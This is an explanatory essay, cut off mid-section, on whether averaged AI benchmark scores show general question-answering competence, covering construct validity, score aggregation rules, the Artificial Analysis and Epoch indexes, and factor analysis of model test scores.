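# Can average benchmark scores show that an AI answers questions well in general?

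## What an average score is taken to show

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Most people use one as a chatbot that answers questions. Developers and outside testers compare these models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions with one point for each answer that matches the key. Since one benchmark covers only some kinds of question, testers often run a model on many and combine the results into a single number, called an aggregate score or index. The simplest aggregate is a plain average. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known index.

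Readers tend to take a high average score as evidence that a model answers questions well in general. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues went further in 2023, announcing that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed "sparks of artificial general intelligence". *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) cites their paper as part of a wider habit among developers and their allies of claiming generalised intelligence, often from a huge set of limited benchmark scores. Milder forms of this habit persist. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities, so that a high score on a set of mathematics problems is treated as an ability to reason mathematically. People outside the field mostly care about that ability rather than the set of problems, because they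 want the model to file their taxes or teach their children.

Kearns makes a decent argument for averaging. Any one benchmark may have mistakes in its answer key or questions that leaked into a model's training data, but averaging many benchmarks should partly cancel these errors, by the law of large numbers. This works only to the extent that the errors are independent. If every test leaves out the same thing, or overstates models' ability in the same way, adding more tests makes the average more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

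### What an adviser needs

"Answers questions well in general" is too loose to test as it stands. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), drawing on work by Wallach and colleagues, separates a broad everyday notion from the precise definition that a researcher adopts for some purpose, and argues that the definition has to come first, because otherwise there is nothing to check the test against. The purpose of interest in this case is advice: someone brings a question, gets an answer and perhaps acts on it. Question-answering competence is then the ability to answer the questions people bring, judged by breadth, calibration and reliability. Breadth means adequate accuracy across all the subjects and kinds of question that users raise, and not only on average. Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are right. Reliability means giving equally good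 answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. (Test theorists use the same word for low measurement error, which is a quality of a test. The reliability that an adviser needs is a quality of the answers.)

An adviser needs all of these because the person asking has only one question and usually cannot check the answer. A model can fall short on any of them and still have a high average score, as some invented figures illustrate.

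Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right in nine subjects and 35% in a tenth, drug interactions. Its average is 89%, but a user who asks only about drug interactions gets a wrong answer about two times in three.

Suppose a model gets 89% of answers right in every subject area but states 99% confidence in each one. Its users would expect one mistake in a hundred answers but get eleven, and the stated confidence wouldn't help them tell which answers were wrong. A second model with the same accuracy might express doubt about most of its wrong answers, which would make it a much safer adviser. A scoring rule that counts only right answers would give both models the same score.

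An average score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. Suppose two models each get 89% of questions right on every run. If the first model's mistakes fall at random, asking it each question twice will produce one right and one wrong answer about a fifth of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20). If the second model always misses the same 11%, this will never happen.

### Construct validity

Psychologists face a similar problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. A test of either needs an argument connecting the score to the quality it is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account. A construct is a quality that a researcher postulates and infers from test results. Testers often don't need a construct. An employer who uses a block-manipulation test to predict job performance needs only predictive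 validity, which is how well the score predicts results that were not used to compute it. A tester who has defined the full set of relevant tasks needs only content validity, which means that the test samples those tasks properly. Construct validity matters when no single outcome or list of tasks adequately defines the quality. General question answering seems to be such a case, because nobody has a full list of the questions people might ask.

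Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation shows how well X predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Researchers can decide between the two explanations by testing for other relationships that one predicts and the other does not. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of expected relationships a nomological network. They add that a test is never simply "valid" for a construct, and that researchers should state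 how valid it is.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines construct validity for language models in almost the same way, as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the quality it is meant to measure. Its example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. A model's correct answers to these problems don't guarantee that it used multi-step reasoning.

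To support a claim about what a test measures, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two patterns of evidence. Tests of the same construct should agree, preferably when they use very different methods (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). One of their examples, a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, shows why the second check matters. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated only .10 to .16. Someone who saw only the peer ratings might have concluded that good qualities go together, but much of the agreement came from having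 children rate one another.

If ten averaged benchmarks all use short exam questions with one correct answer, their agreement may partly reflect skill with that format. A claim of general competence therefore requires agreement with quite different kinds of measurement, and some evidence that the score doesn't mainly reflect something narrower, such as the ability to follow formatting instructions.

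In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, not to the test itself. The same average could therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Messick says a test can go wrong by missing parts of the construct it is meant to measure or by measuring something irrelevant. The irrelevant part can lower scores, as when a history test demands more reading skill than history requires, or raise them, as when a musician already knows the piece in a sight-reading exercise.

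Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity. A bad outcome makes a test invalid only when it results from something the test missed or wrongly included. If people come to harm because they trusted a high-scoring model on a subject that no benchmark covered, that is evidence against reading the score as general competence. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are incompatible concerns that should not share one name. The professional testing standards in the United States keep them together, defining validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation for a proposed use (Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Cizek's separation helps keep track of the argument, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a model still needs to know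 whether the score supports that use.

A more basic worry is that theories built for people may not fit machines. *Position* (2025), which calls for basing AI evaluation on an explicit theory of capability, argues that models break behavioural assumptions inherited from human testing, citing how sharply they can react to small, innocent changes in input. An examiner can usually assume that a student who solves a problem would also solve it with the names changed, but has to check whether a model would. This seems more a reason to write down validity theory's assumptions than to drop the theory.

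### From answers to advice

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, turned this advice into a procedure. In Kane's argument-based approach, a score supports a decision only through a chain of inferences, and the person making the claim has to state each inference and the assumptions behind it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, who adapt the approach to machine learning, put it in a line of logic:

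M(F) ∧ A → I

Measurements on a set of models imply very little without assumptions that connect them to the intended inference. One procedure is to define that inference, specify the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. For a language model, scoring goes from its answers to a score, generalisation from that score to performance on the wider set of similar questions, extrapolation from there to performance on the questions users ask, and implications from that performance to useful advice.

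A score can misrepresent the answers if the answer key is wrong, or if a program that checks for exact matches rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. These faults are comparatively easy to fix.

Generalisation is where the mathematics is most settled. Let f be the model, xᵢ a question, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ a penalty, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error on a benchmark of n questions is

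R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the quantity of interest is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the expected penalty on a new question from the same population. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify moving from one to the other: the test questions are independent of the model, so that nobody trained it on them; they are independent random draws from a single population; and there are enough of them. On the last point, a score of 80% on 200 randomly drawn questions carries a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level, and on 20,000 questions about 0.6. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, though the margins may widen. What breaks this link most obviously is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data.

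Even a perfect estimate of R(f) describes only the population of questions from which the test was drawn. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, which applies Kane's ideas to school examinations, distinguishes the tasks that an exam might reasonably have included from the much larger domain of all tasks that call on the same trait. Extrapolation is the inference from the first to the second, and adding more questions of the same kind does not help to justify it. An average over ten benchmarks describes a mixture of ten populations in proportions that the tester chose, and users have no reason to ask questions in those proportions. The extrapolation fails if their questions cover other subjects, leave out details that exam questions always supply, or have no single correct answer. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* notes that performance on a benchmark often predicts performance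 on similar test sets for the same task, but that claims about real-world reliability often lack support. In Kane's terms, the first inference is generalisation and the second is extrapolation, which often goes unexamined.

Even if a high average score shows that an AI gives good answers, those answers may not amount to useful advice. A user may leave out the fact that matters, misread a correct answer, or believe a wrong one because it is worded confidently. An average also gives equal weight to a mistake about a film's release date and a mistake about a drug dose. Researchers have studied usefulness to people less often than technical performance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation, and 15% combined the two.

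### Ranking, tracking and certifying

People use an average score to rank models, to track progress over time, and to certify that a model is good enough to rely on. Some of these uses require more of the reasoning from score to general ability to hold than others, and people often switch between them without noticing.

If three models average 90, 85 and 80% on a set of benchmarks, but users' questions are harder and each model scores 20 points lower on them, the ranking stays the same. The ranking holds as long as the gap between test and practice is similar across models, or differs too little to change their order. That condition would fail if one developer had tuned its model to the tests much more than the others had.

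An average score can track progress only if the gap between score and ability stays about the same over time. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, discuss the equivalent problem with coached pupils. The test still measures intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score. A rising average on an unchanged set of benchmarks could reflect either kind of improvement. A benchmark can also register almost no further progress once scores are close to the maximum. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that current methods read with about 99.87% accuracy.

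Certification requires an absolute level of performance, which a ranking does not provide. In the example, a user who took the top score to mean "right nine times in ten" would get three wrong answers in ten, even from the best model available. The user also has to set a threshold, based on how serious a mistake would be, and decide whether strength in one subject may make up for weakness in another. Messick raises this last point about a placement test that Kane had analysed, which assigned students to remedial algebra or to calculus. A total score lets good work on some algebra skills compensate for poor work on others. Requiring a minimum score on each skill prevents this and might place students better. A plain average of benchmarks allows the same kind of compensation as a total score. A model with 95% in nine subjects and 35% in drug interactions would outrank one with 85% in all ten,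 although the second would be better for a pharmacist's customer.

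## How test results are combined into one number

Testing two models on nine benchmarks gives nine comparisons, which seldom all favour the same model, but someone choosing between the models usually wants a single answer. Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, concedes that its index may not suit every use but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". As a claim about comparing models, this is fairly plausible. However, any single number depends on a rule for combining scores, and sensible rules can rank the same models differently.

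### Averages and weights

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, divide these rules into cardinal ones, which use the scores themselves, and ordinal ones, which use only the order of the models on each benchmark. The simplest cardinal rule is the plain mean. If sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j, and there are k benchmarks, the mean for model i is

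s̄ᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

A weighted mean replaces 1/k with a separate weight wⱼ for each benchmark, and the weights add up to 1. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes ranking by the mean as following "unspoken utilitarian principles". With equal weights, a point gained on any test makes up for a point lost on any other.

A point may not mean the same thing on every test, however. Suppose model A scores 90 on a law test and 40 on a physics test, while model B scores 80 and 49. A leads on the raw mean, by 65 to 64.5. Now suppose that scores on the law test vary widely across models, with a standard deviation of 10, and scores on the physics test vary less, with a standard deviation of 5. A standardised mean expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the test's average. The test averages lower both models' totals equally, so a comparison can leave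 them out:

A: (90/10 + 40/5) / 2 = 8.5

B: (80/10 + 49/5) / 2 = 8.9

B now leads. Dividing by the standard deviations ranks the models in the same order as giving physics two thirds of the weight and law one third. B leads whenever law counts for less than about 47%, and nothing about the two tests makes 50% the correct weight. Standardising isn't neutral either, because the standard deviations depend on which models the tester included. Adding a few models that are very weak at physics could raise the physics standard deviation to 10 and put A back in the lead.

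Guessing causes a similar problem. A model that picks at random gets about 25% on a test with four options per question, so some testers rescale each score s to (s − g)/(1 − g), which turns a score equal to the guessing rate g into zero. If the physics test has four options per question and the law test is not multiple choice, A's 40 becomes 20 and B's 49 becomes 32. The means are then 55 for A and 56 for B, so this correction reverses the order even without standardising.

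### Counting wins

HELM, a suite of tests that researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2022, avoided the problem of scale by ranking models on their mean win rate. The tester compares every pair of models on every benchmark and counts how often each model comes out ahead. With m models and k benchmarks,

Wᵢ = (comparisons that model i wins) / (k(m − 1))

In the example, A wins on law and B wins on physics, so each has a win rate of 50%. Depending on how the same four scores are combined, A leads, B leads or the two tie.

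A win rate leaves out how large each win was. It also depends on which other models are in the table, as a constructed example from Zhang and Hardt shows. Models P, Q and R take nine tests. From best to worst, the order is P, Q, R on four tests, Q, R, P on three, and R, P, Q on two. P and Q tie, each winning 10 of their 18 comparisons. Adding a model N that finishes below Q on all nine tests but above P on three gives P 16 wins out of 27 and Q 19. Q now leads, although the results among P, Q and R haven't changed.

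This happens with real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) took HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and ranked models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length of answer. On the high-school world history questions, adding the older model Llama-2 to a list of fifteen moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had previously beaten. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Accuracy and speed conflict more than two tests of accuracy usually would, so reversals are probably less common when only accuracy tests are combined.

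Simple majority voting can fail to rank models. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so the results form a cycle and give no ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures.

These are instances of a general result about voting, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. In Zhang and Hardt's version, benchmarks are the voters and models are the candidates. Given at least three of each, no ordinal rule can meet all of these conditions:

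- It produces a ranking for every possible pattern of results.
- No single benchmark always decides the order.
- If every benchmark puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.

Win rates break the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues reply that the first condition is stricter than a tester needs, since real results don't form every possible pattern. Majority voting gives a consistent order if, for example, the models can be lined up so that on each measure one model is best and, on either side of it, models rank lower the further away they are. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM, and in 1,426 of them this structure held for all 57 subjects. So a tester can sometimes avoid the impossibility, but has to check whether the results have a suitable structure.

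Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to means, because they use more information than the order of the models. But means have a related weakness: the overall ranking can change even when the order of models on each test stays the same. Zhang and Hardt measured this by changing tests in ways that preserve that order, such as replacing part of an answer key with random answers. If a tester did this to half the law key in the earlier example, A's score would fall from 90 to about 45 and B's from 80 to about 40. A would still be ahead on law, but B would lead on the mean by 44.5 to 42.5.

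Zhang and Hardt examined seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmark suites. The more the tests in a suite disagreed about the order of models, the more an irrelevant change could disturb the overall ranking. No suite had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between a suite of identical tests, which is perfectly stable, and a suite whose tests rank models at random. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary changes presumably disturb rankings less. Still, the trade-off makes general competence hard to measure. Campbell and Fiske advised looking for agreement between very different kinds of test, but when such tests disagree, the overall order depends heavily on how the tester scaled and weighted them.

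Win rates are, however, harder to rig than mean scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a table. They assumed that this training would put the model first on each chosen test and change nothing else. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median number of tasks needed was 13 when models were ranked by mean score and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate. In a mean score, a very large gain on one task can make up for losses on several others, but in a win rate it counts only as beating every other model on that task.

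### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

Some work has no answer key. If two models each write a market analysis, a judge can say which is better more easily than give either one a mark out of 100. A rating system turns many such judgements into a scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that model i beats model l depends on the difference between their strengths θ:

P(i beats l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θₗ))

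The tester finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, follow the same curve with different units. By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 means the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the tester has to fix one model's rating as a reference point.

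The gap between two ratings has an exact meaning, but only in terms of the chance of winning. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that raising your chance of outscoring someone on a maths test from 50% to 73%, and then to 88%, isn't the same as gaining two equal amounts of mathematical ability.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The best-known index, from Artificial Analysis, combines several of these methods. It is a weighted mean of nine evaluations, grouped into four categories that each count for 25%. The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026. It keeps the weights of version 5.0 but changes how one physics test is graded.

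| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to open-source programs | 132 | 15% |
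| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do computing tasks through typed commands | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows on a computer | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions on 42 topics | 3,000 | 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

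Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, based partly on panels of language models that compare pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis sets the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 and converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to its index, and every further 100 Elo points add 0.75. The divisor also affects how much the test counts. If it were 1000 instead of 2000, each Elo point would add twice as much to the index, even though the published weight would still be 15%.

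The total can hide large differences between categories. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 as of early November 2026. Its category scores were 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. People who want help with office documents should expect different results from those who want help with physics.

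The index also relies less on question-answering tests than it used to. In September 2025, version 3.0 still contained MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam, and added two sets of agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro and a mathematics competition. GPQA Diamond, another multiple-choice test, was removed in September 2026. In the current version, five evaluations with a combined weight of 60% are agent tasks, and only the General category, with a weight of 25%, is based on questions that a model answers without documents or tools. This probably makes the index more useful to companies that want to automate work, but it now mostly measures something other than how well a model answers questions.

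The treatment of false answers shows how much the weights matter. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. If a developer cut this rate from 57% to 4% and nothing else changed, the model would be a much better adviser, but the index would rise by only 0.05 × 53 = 2.65 points. A gain of about 18 percentage points on FrontierCode would add as much.

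Changing the graders can also have an effect of this size. In August 2026 the company replaced the language models that graded three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Artificial Analysis uses other weights for other purposes. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers particular professions, gives non-hallucination a weight of 15% in law and in finance, 10% in healthcare and 5% in strategy and operations. With the legal weight, the same cut in hallucinations would add about 8 points.

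### Sampling error and saturation

Even with settled weights, an index has sampling error, because the tasks on each test are only a sample of those that the tester might have set. If benchmark j has nⱼ independent pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of a weighted mean is

SE = √( Σⱼ wⱼ² sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) / nⱼ )

Half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from four tests with 40, 66, 70 and 132 tasks. If a model scores 50% on each, the standard errors of the four scores are 7.9, 6.2, 6.0 and 4.4 percentage points. Multiplying these by the tests' weights (0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15) gives 0.79, 0.62, 0.90 and 0.65. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined standard error of about 1.5 index points. The 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points either way, before counting any error from the other five evaluations.

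This margin is rough, and it shrinks when scores are far from 50% or when a test gives partial credit, as FrontierCode does. When two models take the same tests, an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects both, so the gap between them is more certain than either score alone. Artificial Analysis runs each task in these tests three or five times, which evens out a model's good and bad attempts but doesn't add new tasks. A one-point lead still seems too small to base a choice on.

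Saturation makes it even harder to tell the leading models apart. Suppose every leading model scores 95% on five of ten tests. A four-point lead on each of the other five then becomes a two-point lead on the mean. The saturated tests still make up half the weight in the mean but don't affect how these models rank.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is. For each of sixty benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. They found that 29 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more).

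That count of "nearly half" is a loose estimate, partly because it depends on an unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error using the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. Treating the test as if it had 100 questions gives a saturation index of about 0.8, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions across their sample, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% of them remained in the same saturation band. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so it can be high for a test on which the top five models all do equally badly.

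The comparisons between benchmarks seem more useful. Age and size were most consistently related to saturation. Older and smaller tests were more saturated, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the sixty benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues advise testers to use larger tests, refresh them, publish the uncertainty and decide in advance when to retire them. They add that saturation may be good news, since it can mean models have mastered the task.

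### Comparing scores over time

Replacing saturated tests lets an index separate the leading models again, but the old and new scores measure different things. For example, the hard subset of CritPt v2 contains 40 of its 70 problems, because Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset, even though its ability in physics is the same.

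The index went through nine numbered versions in the first eleven months of 2026. When version 4.0 came out in January, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In July, under version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the same score for GLM-5.2, nine points behind the leader. The tests had changed in between, so the matching scores don't show that GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2.

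Even small revisions can change the ranking. In July, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 51. By mid-August, after the change of graders, Willison (2026) listed GLM-5.2 at 53 and Luna at 52.

One solution is to run every old model on the new tests. This costs money, and developers may have withdrawn some of them. On 2 November 2026, shortly after version 5.0 appeared, 87 models in Raschka's gallery had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a total under the new version. Raschka therefore stores the scores from each version separately.

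### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another solution is to estimate how hard each test is and adjust for it, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI argues that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so tracking progress for longer requires combining several.

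Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the basic formula. The predicted score of model i on benchmark j is

score = σ(αⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Cᵢ is the model's capability, Dⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αⱼ is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores approach 0% for much weaker models and 100% for much stronger ones.

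Models that take the same two tests show how much harder one test is than the other. Suppose an easy test and a hard test each have a slope of 1, and one model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. According to the formula, its capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the difficulties are two units apart. A second model takes only the easy test and scores 88%, which puts it two units above that test's difficulty. A third takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which puts it level with that test's difficulty. The second and third models therefore have the same estimated capability, although they took different tests and their raw scores are 38 points apart.

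Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer results. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Ho and colleagues set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande.

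The formula also partly corrects for saturation. The curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 100%, so models with widely different capabilities would all score about 98%. A saturated test therefore has little effect on the order of the leading models, which depends mainly on harder tests. A plain mean would still give the saturated test full weight.

Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the method. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that a single value means nothing by itself, but that differences between models are meaningful. But small differences often aren't clear. In a table from mid-2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 161.00 (interval 158.2 to 169.2) and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.29 (interval 158.4 to 170.3).

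Some evidence suggests that the combined number is more informative than its parts. Ho and colleagues used capability to predict "time horizons", the evaluation group METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, while the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. This is the predictive validity that Cronbach and Meehl described, but it concerns success at tasks, which may not carry over to giving advice.

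The method has weaknesses that a user of the index should know about:

- For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI takes the best score across settings such as different levels of effort, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. A user with the standard settings may get worse answers.
- The choice of tests still affects the weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.
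- Values can shift when Epoch AI adds data. GPT-5 nano has a value of 138.8 in one Epoch AI table and 140.9 in another, presumably because they come from different fits.
- Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ.

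The largest assumption is that one number per model is enough. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. But the predictions were decent overall, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Epoch AI justifies the single scale by noting that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, with a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

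## Why scores on different tests rise together

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on many others, as language models do. Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated subjects too (Ilić, 2023, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*). To explain this, he proposed a single underlying trait, general intelligence or *g*, in a 1904 paper. He also developed factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations among many scores with a few unobserved variables, called factors.

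A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests of language models. They put the average between tests of human abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50. Test scores therefore seem more closely correlated in models than in people, at least on the tests researchers usually choose.

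### From correlations to factors

Suppose that 100 models take tests in law, history, algebra and physics, and that their scores correlate like this:

| | Law | History | Algebra | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| History | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algebra | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Physics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

With one factor, the analyst assumes that each score has a shared part and a part peculiar to the test:

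zᵢⱼ = λⱼFᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model i on test j. Fᵢ is the model's position on the factor, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that test, including measurement error. The loading λⱼ is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between tests j and k is the product of their loadings, λⱼλₖ.

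The analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Each test in the example has the same set of correlations with the others, so all four get the same loading. The closest fit is λ² = 0.6, the average of the six correlations, which makes each loading about 0.77. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, so this factor accounts for 60% of each test's variance.

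But one factor doesn't fit these data very well. It predicts a correlation of 0.6 between any two tests, which is too low for law and history and too high for law and algebra. Adding a second factor solves the problem. All four tests then load 0.81 on the first factor, while law and history load 0.39 on the second and algebra and physics load −0.39. The predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. This gives 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8 for law and history and for algebra and physics, and 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5 for any other two tests, as observed. The first factor explains 65% of the variance and the second 15%.

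Other loadings fit the data equally well, because an analyst can rotate the factors, like turning the axes of a graph, without changing any predicted correlation. After a 45-degree rotation, law and history load 0.84 on one factor and 0.30 on the other, and the reverse is true for algebra and physics. The results now look like two separate abilities, one for the humanities and one for mathematics, each explaining 40% of the variance. There is no longer a general factor, although the data are the same. Varimax, a popular method, looks for rotations that give each factor high loadings on a few tests. Ilić avoided it because rotations that keep factors uncorrelated rule out a general factor mathematically.

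An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. In the example, law and history would load 0.89 on one factor, algebra and physics would load 0.89 on the other, and the two factors would correlate at about 0.63. The general tendency still appears, now as the correlation between the factors.

Principal component analysis, a related method, builds weighted sums of the test scores, called components, without separating the shared part of a score from the specific part. The first component captures as much of the total variance as one weighted sum can, the second captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. In the example, the first component is the average of the four standardised scores. It captures 70% of the variance, compared with 60% for the single factor, because it includes some variance that belongs to individual tests, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable.

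### Choosing the number of factors

Each component's eigenvalue is its variance, on a scale where a single standardised test has a variance of 1. The four eigenvalues in the example are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Analysts use several rules to decide how many components to keep.

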